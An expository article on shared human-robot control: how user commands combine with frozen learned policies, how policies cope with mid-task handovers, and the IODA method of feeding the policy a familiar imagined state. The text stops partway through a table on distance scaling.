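# When a user overrides part of a learned robot policy: unexpected behaviour and how predictable policies help with new tasks

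## How a person and a learned policy share control of a robot

In shared control, a person's commands and the actions of a learned program together determine how a robot moves. For example, a robot arm might be trained to carry cups of liquid from place to place. To water a flower bed, its owner could have it carry a cup over the bed while turning its wrist by remote control so that the cup pours. But because the training penalised spilling, the robot may stop or swerve once the cup tilts, instead of continuing along the bed.

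Roboticists call the learned program a policy. It maps what the robot senses (its state) to its next action. The owner's direct control of the wrist is called teleoperation. The policy here is frozen, meaning its parameters do not change during use, so its response to a tilted cup comes from training that ended before anyone considered the flower task. In *Imagining In-distribution States*, Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues (2024) set up this situation with a real arm and small beads instead of water, and found that people poured better when the robot moved as they expected.

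### What training covers

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The state describes the situation at one moment, and the action is what the robot does next. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward is a number that scores each step. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a robot arm's state can contain the positions and velocities of its joints, and its action can be a list of torques. "Markov" refers to the assumption that earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of what follows once the current state and action are known. In the cup task, the robot loses a little reward every moment until the cup reaches its destination, loses reward for spilling, and gains a large reward on arrival.

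In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error, shifting towards actions that raise the expected total reward. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate the reward that will follow. SAC maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping the choice of action random, which makes the policy explore more widely. The policy still gives up on clearly unpromising avenues, as Haarnoja and colleagues note, so it gathers more experience around high-reward paths than elsewhere.

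Imitation learning trains a policy on records of a demonstrator doing the task. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits the policy to pairs of states and the demonstrator's actions, so the data contain only the states that the demonstrator passed through. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that a single mistake can bring the policy to observations unlike any in the demonstrations, where it makes further mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) adds that in a state absent from the demonstrations, the learner has no information about what the expert would have done and can only act arbitrarily. In the worst case, the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length, and no algorithm avoids this without further assumptions.

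Neither method could cover every situation. Even with only ten positions per joint, an arm with seven joints has ten million postures, not counting differences in speed or in the contents of the cup. A trained network still produces an action in a posture that was absent from its training, and that action may be sensible, but it was never checked during training. A user with a joystick can cause in a second the kind of departure from the training data that a policy's own errors take much longer to build up.

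Recent work often features three other types of policy. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and, guided by the current observation, removes noise in steps until it has an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The diffusion policy in *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) produces 16 actions at a time and executes 8 of them before computing a new chunk. A flow-matching policy also starts from random numbers, but it learns a velocity field that carries them along a smooth path to an action or action chunk. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large policy that maps camera images and a written or spoken instruction to robot actions. VLA models benefit from enormous collections of images and text, but these do not close the gap in coverage. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experience for physical behaviour still comes from demonstrations,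 simulation and real runs.

### Four ways to combine a command with an action

Suppose an action is three numbers, each between −1 and 1: speed along the flower bed, upward speed, and rate of wrist turn. The cup has just begun to tilt. The policy's action is P = (0.6, 0, −0.4), which keeps the cup moving and turns it back upright. The owner pushes the joystick to pour, which gives the command U = (0, 0, 0.8).

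Under **partitioned control**, the person commands some dimensions of the action and the policy commands the rest. If the owner controls the wrist, the robot executes (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the cup pours while it moves. The name comes from Sheidlower and colleagues, but the arrangement is older. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) mention a proposal in which the robot controls the orientation of a cylinder while the user inserts it into a socket. Smith and colleagues mention another system in which the person moves the arm and the policy moves the fingers of a dexterous hand.

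**Blending** executes a weighted average of the user's command U and the policy's command P. Dragan and Srinivasa write it as (1 − α)U + αP, where α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the policy's share. With α = 0.5 the result is (0.3, 0, 0.2). The wrist turns at a quarter of the rate the owner asked for. The arm also slows to half speed, which the owner did not ask for, because an untouched joystick axis counts as a command of zero. Giving different dimensions different weights can avoid this. Smith and colleagues compute α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and blending only the rotation leaves the travel speed unchanged.

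In a **takeover**, the person's command fully replaces the policy's action while it lasts, so the robot executes (0, 0, 0.8) and pours the water over one spot. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) implements takeover as an extreme case of blending. α drops to 0 whenever the size of the command exceeds 0.001, and returns to 1 when the command falls below that threshold. The policy then resumes from whatever state the person has left.

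In **steering**, the robot executes an action that the policy generates. The person's input either influences a frozen policy while it generates the action or selects among the actions it proposes. Suppose the policy proposes (0.6, 0, −0.4), (0.5, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.7, 0, −0.3), and a selection rule picks the one with the wrist turn closest to the owner's 0.8. The robot then executes (0.5, 0.1, −0.1), and no water comes out. Because selection only picks from the policy's proposals, it keeps the robot close to its trained behaviour but cannot produce a pour that the policy never proposes. Methods that influence how the policy generates its action can change the result more.

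This arithmetic describes one instant. A fraction of a second later, the wrist has turned further, and the policy computes its next action from the new state. This matters most for partitioned control, where the person overrides only one number but can indirectly change the others, because the policy's speed along the bed can depend on the angle of the wrist. If it learned to halt during a spill in training, its next action might be (0, 0, −0.9). The owner's command overwrites the last number, and the robot executes (0, 0, 0.8). A takeover would have produced the same action, but here the owner took only the wrist and was relying on the policy for the rest.

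### Outside the training data, or outside the user's experience

The phrase "out of distribution" covers two situations that are worth keeping apart. An out-of-distribution state is one unlike those in the policy's training data. An unfamiliar state is one unlike any that the user has watched the robot handle. The cup example supplies a case for every combination:

| | The user has watched the robot handle it | The user has not |
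|---|---|---|
| **The policy met it in training** | An upright cup on its way to a table | A spilling cup, which training penalised |
| **The policy did not meet it in training** | A shove that the policy happened to cope with in front of the user | A wrist turned further than in any training run |

Sheidlower and colleagues write D for the rollouts that the user has seen, where a rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish. Unless they specify otherwise, they call a state out of distribution if it lies outside D. Such a state is unfamiliar in the sense used above, whether or not the policy was trained on it.

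The spilling cup shows why this matters. A penalty can teach a policy only if training reaches the penalised states. Early in training, an SAC policy acts more or less at random, so it tips cups, loses reward, and gradually learns what to do about a tipped cup. As it improves, it spills less often. By the time an owner watches the finished policy, its rollouts no longer include spills, so the owner has never seen how it handles one, even though it may have had plenty of practice.

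Sheidlower, Aronson and Short (2023), in *Modifying RL Policies with Imagined Actions*, describe such a policy. It learned from its reward to stop moving along its path whenever the cup is not upright, so the owner pours all the water onto one flower. They also built a simulated version, in which an agent moves around a plane. In training, the agent was penalised for leaving a marked workspace, and penalised further for any movement along the y-axis while outside it. A simulated user then took control of the x-axis to bring the agent to subgoals beyond the boundary, leaving the y-axis to the policy. Because of the training penalty, the policy did not move the agent along the y-axis outside the workspace, and the user could not reach the subgoals. The recorded rollouts of the finished policy had contained no sign of this behaviour.

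This owner would benefit from seeing the halting behaviour beforehand, or from a robot that keeps moving as it did in the runs the owner watched. Sheidlower and colleagues try to achieve the second by feeding the policy a familiar state in place of the real one. More training on spills would not help, because it would make the robot halt more reliably.

Sheidlower and colleagues also define surprise mathematically. A function W maps the current state to the next state the user expects, and surprise is the distance between that expected state and the one that actually follows. If the cup is 30 cm along the bed, the owner expects it to be at 33 cm a moment later, and the robot halts, the distance is 3 cm. Nobody can observe W directly, so they assume that people in a new situation expect the robot to do what it did in the most similar situation they have seen. This seems reasonable when the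 robot is carrying the cup steadily in a straight line. It is less obviously right for a user who reasons about what the robot should do when the cup starts to spill.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

An earlier robotics paper, *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013), distinguishes two properties that people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer infer that goal from the movement.

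The two can conflict, and the experiments in the 2013 paper support this. When a robot hand reaches for one of two objects that stand side by side, anyone who knows the target would expect a straight reach, but for the first part of the movement the hand could be heading for either object. A reach that swings wide, away from the wrong object, reveals the target early but looks odd to someone who already knew it. The journal version, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), scores the predictability of a path as exp(−C), where C is the path's cost as the observer sees it, for instance its length. The most predictable path is therefore the one with the lowest cost.

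The owner at the flower bed needs the robot to move predictably. They already know where the cup is going, and a wide arc meant to show the destination would carry the water off the bed.

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to pursue its goal as efficiently as possible, whereas Sheidlower and colleagues assume that behaviour is predictable if the user has seen similar behaviour before. The two accounts agree for an upright cup but can differ for a tilted one. An observer who knew that the robot was penalised for spilling might well expect it to stop, while an observer who relied on past runs would expect it to carry on. Testing with real users would be needed to find out which they expect, and the answer may vary from person to person.

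### Helping with a goal, or using a known motion

Most earlier research on shared control had the robot predict the person's goal. In this approach, called shared autonomy, the robot treats the person's commands as evidence about the goal and helps to reach it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) give a simplified scoring rule that compares the route to each goal through the person's current position with the direct route from the start. Suppose the person has moved 3 units. Goal A is 2 units from the current position and 3 from the start, so the route through the current position is 2 units longer than the direct one. Goal B is 4 units from the current position and 6 from the start, so its detour is 1 unit. The scores are exp(−2) for A and exp(−1) for B. If both goals were equally likely at first, B now has a probability of about 73%, even though A is closer.

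The robot can then help more as its confidence grows. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) had the robot help even before it had settled on one goal, by choosing actions that reduce the expected remaining cost across all the candidate goals. People using this system to grasp objects finished faster and with less input than with a standard method that predicts a goal and then blends the user's commands with the robot's. But they tended to prefer the standard method, and cited a trade-off between speed and keeping control.

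Both designs rely on a set of goals that the robot can represent. The cup-carrying robot's set contains places to put a cup, but not watering flowers. One of Dragan and Srinivasa's measures of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cut-off. If the cup is 10 cm from the predicted goal and the cut-off is 40 cm, confidence is 0.75. If α equals that confidence, the earlier numbers blend to (0.45, 0, −0.1). The last number is negative, so the cup turns upright while the owner is still twisting it to pour. Given the robot's goals, this is good assistance, because it corrects what appears to be a clumsy input on the way to the table.

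The owner has no use for such help. Here the person does the predicting instead of the robot: they have watched it carry cups, and their plan relies on it doing so again. The plan works even if the robot has no representation of the flowers. Some goal-inferring systems can add new goals to their set, but Sheidlower and colleagues object that the user must first demonstrate the task, or one like it, without assistance. Blending does not require a set of goals. Smith and colleagues assume none, and adjust α according to how closely the person's command agrees with the policy's action, how unusual the current observation is relative to the training data, and how hard the person pushes.

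## Agents that take over from another controller mid-task

When a user overrides part of a robot's policy, the policy may have to continue from a state that the user chose. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) measured how well policies do this on a large scale in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, with trained agents in place of people. One agent controlled a simulated robot, and then a separately trained agent took over from wherever the first had left it. The second agents ran well from the usual starting position, but many fell soon after taking over.

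### The relay test

A fair test must use states from which success is still possible, since no policy can keep a humanoid upright once it has fallen halfway. Lan and colleagues call a state controllable if it occurs in a run with a high total reward and at least L steps of that run remain. The run shows that some policy could continue from that state. In the main experiments, L was 500 and a full run lasted 1,000 steps, so every handover came in the first half of a run.

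Their procedure, relay-evaluation, has five steps:

1. Train ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four simulated bodies, 160 agents in all.
2. Have one agent, the "stranger", complete 200 runs, and keep the 100 with the highest reward.
3. Pick five states from each of those runs.
4. Put a different agent in control at each of the 500 states and let it continue for 500 steps.
5. Count how often the simulator ends the run early because the robot has fallen.

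The algorithms were SAC, TD3, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a version of PPO designed to withstand errors in what the agent senses. TD3 is closely related to SAC but has no bonus for randomness. PPO learns only from its latest runs and limits how far each update can change the policy.

The table gives failure rates for SAC and PPO when the stranger was trained with the same algorithm and differed only in its random seed. The "own states" columns show how often the strangers themselves failed from the states they had supplied.

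| Body | SAC, own states | SAC, another SAC agent's states | PPO, own states | PPO, another PPO agent's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (two legs, arms) | 0.92% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d (two legs, moves in a plane) | 0.78% | 26.9% | 0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.37% | 32.6% | 0.85% | 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.63% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Failure rates varied widely between pairs of agents. For SAC on the Humanoid, the standard deviation was 34 percentage points, so some pairs changed over with little trouble while others nearly always failed. The worst average failure rate was 96.2%, for TD3 agents that took over a Humanoid from the hardened PPO agents. When Lan and colleagues let SAC Humanoids continue after a "fall", about 31% still earned less than 500 in reward over the next 500 steps, where roughly 2,800 was normal, so an overly strict definition of a fall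 does not explain the results.

On the Ant, failure rates stayed between about 2% and 10% for every combination of algorithms. The Ant's four legs hold it up while the new agent settles into its own way of moving, whereas a Humanoid has very little time to correct the same sort of error. A robot arm bolted to a table is more like the Ant in this respect. But the test counts only falls as failures, so an Ant that stopped moving after the handover would have passed. A low failure rate on a stable body therefore does not rule out the halting at the flower bed.

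### Different postures for the same task

To find out why good agents failed, Lan and colleagues took the two best Humanoid agents from each of SAC, TD3 and PPO and sampled 5,000 states from each agent's runs. They plotted the states in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tends to place similar states close together. The six agents' states formed separate patches with almost no overlap, even when two agents shared an algorithm. This suggests that each agent's ordinary states were out of distribution for the other five, although distances on a t-SNE plot are not reliable enough to show how far apart the agents' states were.

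Watching the robots showed that each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, which differed from agent to agent. An agent that took over therefore had to move the body into its own posture without falling over, which it had never needed to do in training. Speed may matter as well. SAC agents failed only 16.6% of the time when taking over from SAC agents trained with randomly chosen settings, and Lan and colleagues suggest that some of those agents ran more slowly and so were easier to take over from.

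The hardened agents, which are trained with small, deliberately harmful errors in their observations, fell less often than ordinary PPO agents on the Humanoid (63 to 77%, against 78 to 93%) and on the Hopper, but slightly more often on Walker2d. Their training differs from a handover because false sensor readings don't move the body away from the agent's usual path, as a handover from an unfamiliar controller does.

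A person watching the agents beforehand would have seen none of this. Runs from a SAC Humanoid's usual starting position showed it only in its own posture, and it fell in fewer than 1% of them.

### Value estimates as a warning

Lan and colleagues also checked whether SAC's estimate of future reward could predict failure. They write this estimate as Q(s, π(s)), the value of taking the action that the policy π chooses in state s. On the Humanoid, it averaged 590 in the agents' own states. In states taken from other SAC agents, it averaged 305 when the new agent went on to succeed and 103 when it failed.

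The difference is useful, but the estimate was also low in many states that the agent handled well, so an alarm based on it would often be false. On the Hopper it would hardly work at all, because the three averages were so close (363, 355 and 337). The estimate may also be unreliable in out-of-distribution states, where a warning is most needed, because the network learned from the agent's own experience and, like the policy, is extrapolating there.

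In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, Sun, Li and Tian (2026) trained a warning signal directly on success and failure. They used a frozen copy of π0.5, a VLA model, in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. From each of about 5,000 states, they had π0.5 attempt the rest of the task several times. A state with two successes in five attempts, for example, would get a "help" score of 0.6. They trained a small added network to predict this score from π0.5's internal features. When the predicted score stayed high, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could take over the arm.

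To check the signal, Sun and colleagues let π0.5 continue alone from the states where the signal had first triggered a call for help. π0.5 finished the task in 77.6% of these trials, and in 50.8% of trials that started just before Astra moved the arm. It never failed in the 139 test runs without a call for help. The signal therefore identifies harder states, but most of the flagged attempts would have succeeded without help, including 95.8% of those in one group of easy tasks. A later section covers other detectors of unfamiliar states that need neither a value estimate nor success labels.

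Both signals have a further problem for the owner at the flower bed, who needs to know whether the arm will halt or carry on along the bed. They predict whether the robot will do well at the task it was trained for, and better accuracy would not change that. The cup-carrying robot loses reward when it spills, so its estimated value should fall as the wrist turns in either case.

### Practising from unfamiliar states

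One remedy is to let an agent practise from other agents' states during training. Lan and colleagues tried this with SAC, using up to 16 extra agents to supply starting states. With all 16, the Humanoid's failure rate on states from other SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 13.2%. With only one, it rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent became too specialised to that extra agent's behaviour. Training 16 extra agents also takes 16 times as much experience as training one.

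Their less compute-intensive method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA), takes unfamiliar states from the agent's own earlier training. An agent moves differently early in training from how it moves later, so its old runs contain postures it no longer uses. STA stores states that were followed by good reward over the next 50 steps. About nine in ten new training runs begin from a stored state instead of the usual start. To choose that state, STA draws five candidates from the store and picks the one with the lowest current value estimate, so the agent practises where it is likely to be weakest. These runs last only 100 steps because most failures come soon after a takeover.

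On the Humanoid, STA cut the failure rate on other SAC agents' states from 38.0% to 5.8%, and on the hardened agents' states from 83.8% to 25.2%. Lan and colleagues tried it on three bodies, and most of the reductions were more than threefold. The agents trained for the same number of steps as before and did as well or better from the usual start. Choosing stored states at random, without the value estimate, left the Humanoid's failure rate at 19.7%. Keeping all the old experience in memory but never restarting from it left the rate at about 34%. The agent benefits much more from acting in its old states again than from having records of them.

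Agents trained with STA still run in a single posture. When they take over from an unfamiliar controller, they switch the body to that posture and keep running. Lan and colleagues consider this good, since a faster agent ought to run in its own way. A person who put the robot in a different posture on purpose would be less pleased. Similarly, the cup-carrying robot would recover by turning the cup upright, even if the user had tilted it deliberately.

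Training a policy to recover from difficult states can also worsen its ordinary performance. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected failures from one π0.5 policy in simulation and had a person take over near the start of each failure and finish the task. They trained the policy to imitate 2,320 of these recoveries, then restarted it from failures kept out of training. It recovered 29.4 percentage points more often than a policy given the same number of updates on ordinary demonstrations. But its success rate from normal starts fell by 30 points. Mixing ordinary demonstrations into the training reduced this drop to 16.5 points, although the mixture hardly helped under a stricter time limit.

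STA avoided such a loss, perhaps partly because about half of its practice was still ordinary running. A single full run from the usual start is 1,000 steps, and nine restarts of 100 steps total 900. STA also learns from reward, whereas the *FailPoint-X* policy copied a person's actions, so the two results do not isolate a single cause.

### Robots that resume where a person left them

Lan and colleagues studied small networks that controlled walking bodies, with no human participants. Robot policies have changed a great deal since 2023, and several groups have tested whether large models can continue a task from the middle.

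*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original design. It reconstructs awkward mid-task states by replaying recorded actions, then starts every policy from the same states with the original instruction. On LIBERO, six policies succeeded in 85 to 99% of attempts from the normal start but in 38 to 64% from the reconstructed states. UnifoLM had the highest success rate from the normal start (98.8%) but fell to 48.0% from the reconstructed states, where π0.5 did best (64.4%, down from 94.2%).

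Human operators created 31 of the 200 LIBERO test states by steering the simulated arm into trouble with a hand controller, then finishing the task to show that it was still possible. The six policies' success rates from these states ranged from 39% to 70%. These rates directly measure how well modern policies resume after human control, but they don't show how often a person's input derails a policy in general, because the operators were deliberately creating rare, difficult situations. The researchers also removed the easiest and hardest cases by keeping only states from which a group of four policies had succeeded in between 10% and 90% of trials.

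The *RoboRecover* results also show that a different policy is sometimes the better choice to take over. On a second set of simulated tasks, RoboTwin, four policies recovered from their own earlier failures only 15 to 20% of the time. From the same states, the best of the other policies succeeded in 58 to 70% of attempts. Lan and colleagues took their states from the original agent's successful runs, which gave that agent an advantage, whereas these states came from the original policy's failures. In both cases, a policy can often manage a state from which another fails, and a user would have to know the particular policy to tell which states it can handle.

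The robot's distance from the policy's training data at handover is a rough guide to whether the policy will succeed. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, studied systems in which a general-purpose AI agent, instead of a person, positions a simulated arm and then hands it to a learned policy. In an existing system of this kind, 71.5% of runs succeeded when the agent handed over at the normal starting pose. When the agent moved the arm after a failure and handed over again, the gripper was on average 80 mm from the paths in the training data, and only 36.8% of runs succeeded. Distance can't account for the whole drop, because something had already gone wrong in these runs.

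Fang and colleagues then trained a policy on short segments, such as a single grasp, from many starting poses around the object. This policy succeeded in at least 82% of trials from new poses within 40 mm of its training paths, and in 59% of trials beyond 60 mm. They also gave the AI agent a rule to hand over control 8 to 12 cm above the grasp point. Adding this rule to the existing system, without changing its policy, raised success from 72% to 86%. A person could follow the same rule if the task lets them choose where to hand over.

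Handing control back to the policy also needs care, because it may still have actions left from a chunk it computed before the person moved the arm. The system in *I3L* (2026) discards any pending plan when a person takes over a real arm and again when they let go, then holds the arm still until the policy has made a new plan from the corrected state. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that policies recovered from failures less often as their chunks grew from 4 actions to 32, which is consistent with long chunks delaying the response to a changed situation.

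*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates the decision to hand control back to the policy on a real two-armed robot. While the operator is in charge, the policy keeps proposing short sequences of actions. The system returns control only when both the camera images and the proposed actions resemble those in successful past runs. In ten trials of opening a box that the experimenters had shifted by 5 cm, it handed back control at the right moment every time. With the check on proposed actions switched off, it identified only 56% of the right moments. A scene can look normal again before the policy would act correctly in it, so an operator who judged by appearance alone might hand back control too early.

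### When the person keeps pushing

In relay-evaluation, an agent takes over from another once and completely, so it can use every joint to recover. When SAC Humanoids took over from other SAC agents, 31% had fallen within 100 steps and 38% within 500, so most of these falls happened early, while the agent was still changing posture. In partitioned control, the person would keep control of some joints throughout that period. An agent that had learned to recover by straightening its back could not do so if the person controlled the back with a joystick.

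Continued input can also help, because a person who sees the robot going wrong can correct it. Zhou and colleagues found that a VLA model succeeded more often when users could step in repeatedly than when it worked alone. Those users were helping the model with its task, whereas the owner at the flower bed is pulling the robot away from its task.

Training data rarely cover what happens after a person intervenes. *RaC* (2025), a method for teaching robots to recover from mistakes, ends each data-collection run as soon as the intervention is over. It does this for efficiency, because later states would come from a mixture of human and policy control, and training on them might not help the policy when it works alone. This is sensible for a robot that will always work alone, but a robot that shares control will spend much of its time in those states.

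Relay-evaluation would also exclude the state that matters most to the owner, in which the robot is emptying the cup. A state counts as controllable only if it lies on a run with a high reward, and a robot that loses reward for spilling earns little on a run in which it empties the cup. The owner deliberately puts the robot in this state and keeps it there until the flowers are watered.

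## Replacing the real state with a familiar one

A policy trained to recover from unusual states gets better at returning to its own task, which for the cup-carrying robot means turning the cup upright. The owner at the flower bed wants the cup to stay tilted while the arm keeps moving. In 2023, Sheidlower and colleagues proposed a method for this, Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions (IODA), which changes the policy's input instead of retraining the policy. When the user has brought the robot into an unfamiliar state, IODA gives the policy the most similar state from the runs the user has watched. The robot then carries out the action the policy chooses for that state. With a tilted cup over the flowers, the policy would receive the state of an upright cup at about the same place, and the arm would keep moving along the bed.

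### How an imagined state can reduce surprise

The formal account starts from the Markov decision process for the robot's original task. The paper assumes that taking action a in state s always leads to the same next state, T(s, a). It also assumes that the trained policy, π*, is optimal for the original task. D is the history of π* rollouts that the user has watched.

Partitioned control divides the actions into a set A_U for the user and a set A_R for the robot, which share only the zero action. At the flower bed, A_U contains actions such as (0, 0, 0.8), which only turn the wrist, and A_R contains actions such as (0.6, 0, 0), which only move the arm. Sheidlower and colleagues write u ∘ a for the user's command u combined with the policy's action a. If the policy also produces a number for the wrist, the user's number replaces it.

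W(s) is the state that the user expects to follow s, given D and the user's own command. What actually follows depends on the policy's input. If the policy responds to the real state, the robot reaches N = T(s, u ∘ π*(s)). If it responds to a familiar state s′ from D, the robot reaches N′ = T(s, u ∘ π*(s′)). Acting from s′ is at least as predictable as acting from s if

d(W(s), N′) ≤ d(W(s), N),

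where d is a distance between states. The left side is the user's surprise when the policy responds to s′, and the right side is the surprise when it responds to the real state. T starts from s in both cases, because the arm and the cup are still where they were and only the policy's input has changed.

In the earlier example, the robot stopped 3 cm short of where the owner expected the cup. Suppose that if the cup had been upright at the same place, the policy would have moved it to within 0.5 cm of that point. The upright state then satisfies the inequality, because it reduces the surprise from 3 cm to 0.5 cm.

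IODA never tests this inequality, because a test would need W, which is unknown, and a simulator to compute both next states. Sheidlower and colleagues instead assume that users expect the robot to repeat what it did in the closest state they have seen. If that is exactly right, and the user can also predict the effect of their own command, then W(s) equals N′ for the closest s′, so the left side is zero and the inequality always holds. How well the method works therefore depends on this assumption and on the choice of d, which has to capture what the user would call close.

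### The algorithm

Before IODA can run, someone has to record D and train a detector on its states. The robot then repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The detector checks whether the real state s is unlike the states in D.
2. If it is, a search finds the state s′ in D with the smallest distance d(s, s′).
3. The policy computes an action, a = π*(s′). If s was familiar, the policy uses the real state as usual, so a = π*(s).
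4. The robot reads the user's command u.
5. The robot executes u ∘ a from the real state, which leads to T(s, u ∘ a), and the next round starts from there.

In the earlier example of partitioned control, the policy halted the arm when the cup tilted, so the robot executed only the owner's command, (0, 0, 0.8), and poured everything in one spot. Suppose the policy's action for an upright cup in the same place is (0.6, 0, 0). With IODA, the robot executes (0.6, 0, 0.8) and pours along the bed.

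An imagined state lasts for only one round. The next search starts from the arm's real state, so the imagined cup should move along with the real one. This depends on keeping s and s′ separate, as the 2023 pseudocode does. The version that Sheidlower and colleagues published in 2024 overwrites the real state with the familiar one. If followed literally, it would continue from the imagined state, as if the cup had jumped upright. A real arm cannot do this, but a simulated one could, so the 2023 version is the better one to use in simulation.

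IODA needs the recorded runs and a policy that someone can query with any recorded state. It does not need a reward for watering, a list of possible goals or a demonstration of pouring.

### Detecting an unfamiliar state

The detector in step 1 is Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, designed for cases where only one kind of example is available, here states from D. A neural network φ maps each state x to a point, and training pulls these points towards a fixed centre c. The simpler of two versions minimises the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² over the training states, plus a small penalty on large network weights. A new state's score is the same squared distance. Other states tend to land further from the centre because training pulls only states like those in D towards it. A state counts as out of distribution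 if its score is above a threshold.

The other version also learns a radius R. It minimises

R² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²),

again with a penalty on large weights, where n is the number of training states. The first term shrinks the sphere around c, and the second adds a cost for each training state left outside it. Ruff and colleagues prove that ν is an upper limit on the fraction of training states outside the sphere. With ν = 0.01 and 100,000 states, at most 1,000 familiar states would set off the detector.

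A false alarm on a state from D does no harm in IODA, because the nearest state in D is that state itself. A missed detection matters more, because the policy then responds to the unfamiliar state as it would have without IODA.

In the worst case, the detector never goes off, because the network can make the training loss almost zero by sending every input to c, which makes every state look familiar. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. To avoid it, they fix c before training at the mean of the network's initial outputs. They also leave out constant bias terms and bounded activation functions, because both make it easy for the network to produce the same output for every input. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem.

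How well the detector works depends heavily on the data. In tests on images of handwritten digits, the simpler version gave an unusual image a higher score than a normal one in 88 to nearly 100% of comparisons, depending on the digit. On small colour photographs, it did so in only 51 to 76% of comparisons, and guessing would give 50%. A robot's position and joint angles should be easier to handle than photographs, but the detector may be unreliable for a policy that works from camera images. A later section covers other detectors.

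Sheidlower and colleagues point out that training the detector on D is also a choice about how to model people, because the states it flags represent those where the user would have to guess what comes next. A detector trained on all the states from the policy's training would serve a different purpose, and might classify a spilling cup as normal.

### The navigation experiment

Sheidlower and colleagues tested IODA in the simulated plane described earlier, where the user controls the x-axis and the policy controls the y-axis. An agent learned to travel to any goal point inside a rectangular workspace. Its reward was the negative of its distance from the goal. The user planned to visit a subgoal outside the workspace before going to the main goal.

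Sheidlower and colleagues trained two agents with SAC, partly because Lan and colleagues had found it relatively robust in unfamiliar states. Both agents lost reward for leaving the workspace. The second, described earlier, had an extra penalty for y-axis movement, which encouraged it to return before doing anything else. The researchers then recorded 1,000 rollouts of the trained policies and trained Deep SVDD detectors on the states. For d, they used L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. The simulated user was a controller that always steered x towards the current target.

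Without IODA, the first agent moved erratically outside the workspace and reached both subgoals only half the time, and the second agent blocked the user. With IODA, the user reached every subgoal and then went on easily to the main goal.

For example, suppose the workspace runs from 0 to 1 in both directions, with the main goal at (0.5, 0.9) and a subgoal at (1.3, 0.7). The user has pushed the robot out to (1.3, 0.4). If the watched runs reached that part of the edge, the nearest familiar state is (1.0, 0.4), which is 0.3 away. From there, the policy would head up and to the left. The user controls x, so the robot takes only the upward part of this action. As it rises, the nearest familiar state moves up the edge with it, and the robot passes through the subgoal.

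On its own, the second agent gets stuck because of how control is divided. It learned to return along the x-axis before moving along the y-axis. But the user now controls the x-axis and is holding the robot outside, so the policy's condition for moving again is never met. The cup-carrying robot gets stuck in the same way if it waits for the cup to be upright while the owner holds the wrist.

IODA treats the two agents alike, although their problems have different causes. The first agent extrapolated poorly outside the workspace, and more practice there would probably have made its actions steadier. The second agent had learned its response, so more practice would have strengthened it. A user who has seen the second agent stop outside the workspace once can expect it to stop there again, whereas the first agent's erratic motion is much harder to predict. Suppressing the first agent's behaviour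 removes nothing useful, but a learned response may be there for a good reason, and suppressing it can be unsafe, as the next section discusses.

The experiment is a proof of concept on one simple task. The simulated user could not adapt, whereas a person might have let the second agent back into the workspace, waited for it to move up, and pushed it out again. It also had no expectations, so the results don't show whether people would have predicted the motion that IODA produced. Treating all 1,000 recorded rollouts as runs the user has "seen" is reasonable for a simulated user, but a person will usually have watched far fewer, so many states in a D of that size would be unfamiliar to them.

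### The nearest state depends on the units

In the navigation task, both coordinates are lengths, so adding their differences makes sense. Sheidlower and colleagues acknowledge that distance was fairly well defined there. A robot arm's state mixes lengths with angles, so the choice of units can determine which state is nearest.

Suppose the cup is 0.50 m along the bed and the owner has rolled the wrist by 1.2 radians (about 69 degrees). D contains an upright cup at the same position, (0.50, 0), and a slightly tilted one further on, (0.60, 0.15). The L1 distance is 0 + 1.2 = 1.20 to the first and 0.10 + 1.05 = 1.15 to the second, so IODA picks the second. The policy therefore receives a state 10 cm further along the bed than the real cup. If the policy slows the arm near its destination, the arm will slow down 10 cm early.

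The table repeats the calculation with other scales. For the last row, suppose a typical spread in D is 0.30 m for position and 0.05 radians for roll.

| Scale | Distance to (0.50 m, 0 rad) | Distance to (0.60 m, 0.15 rad) | Position given to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres and radians | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.60 m |
| Centimetres and radians | 1.20 | 11.05 | 0.50 m |
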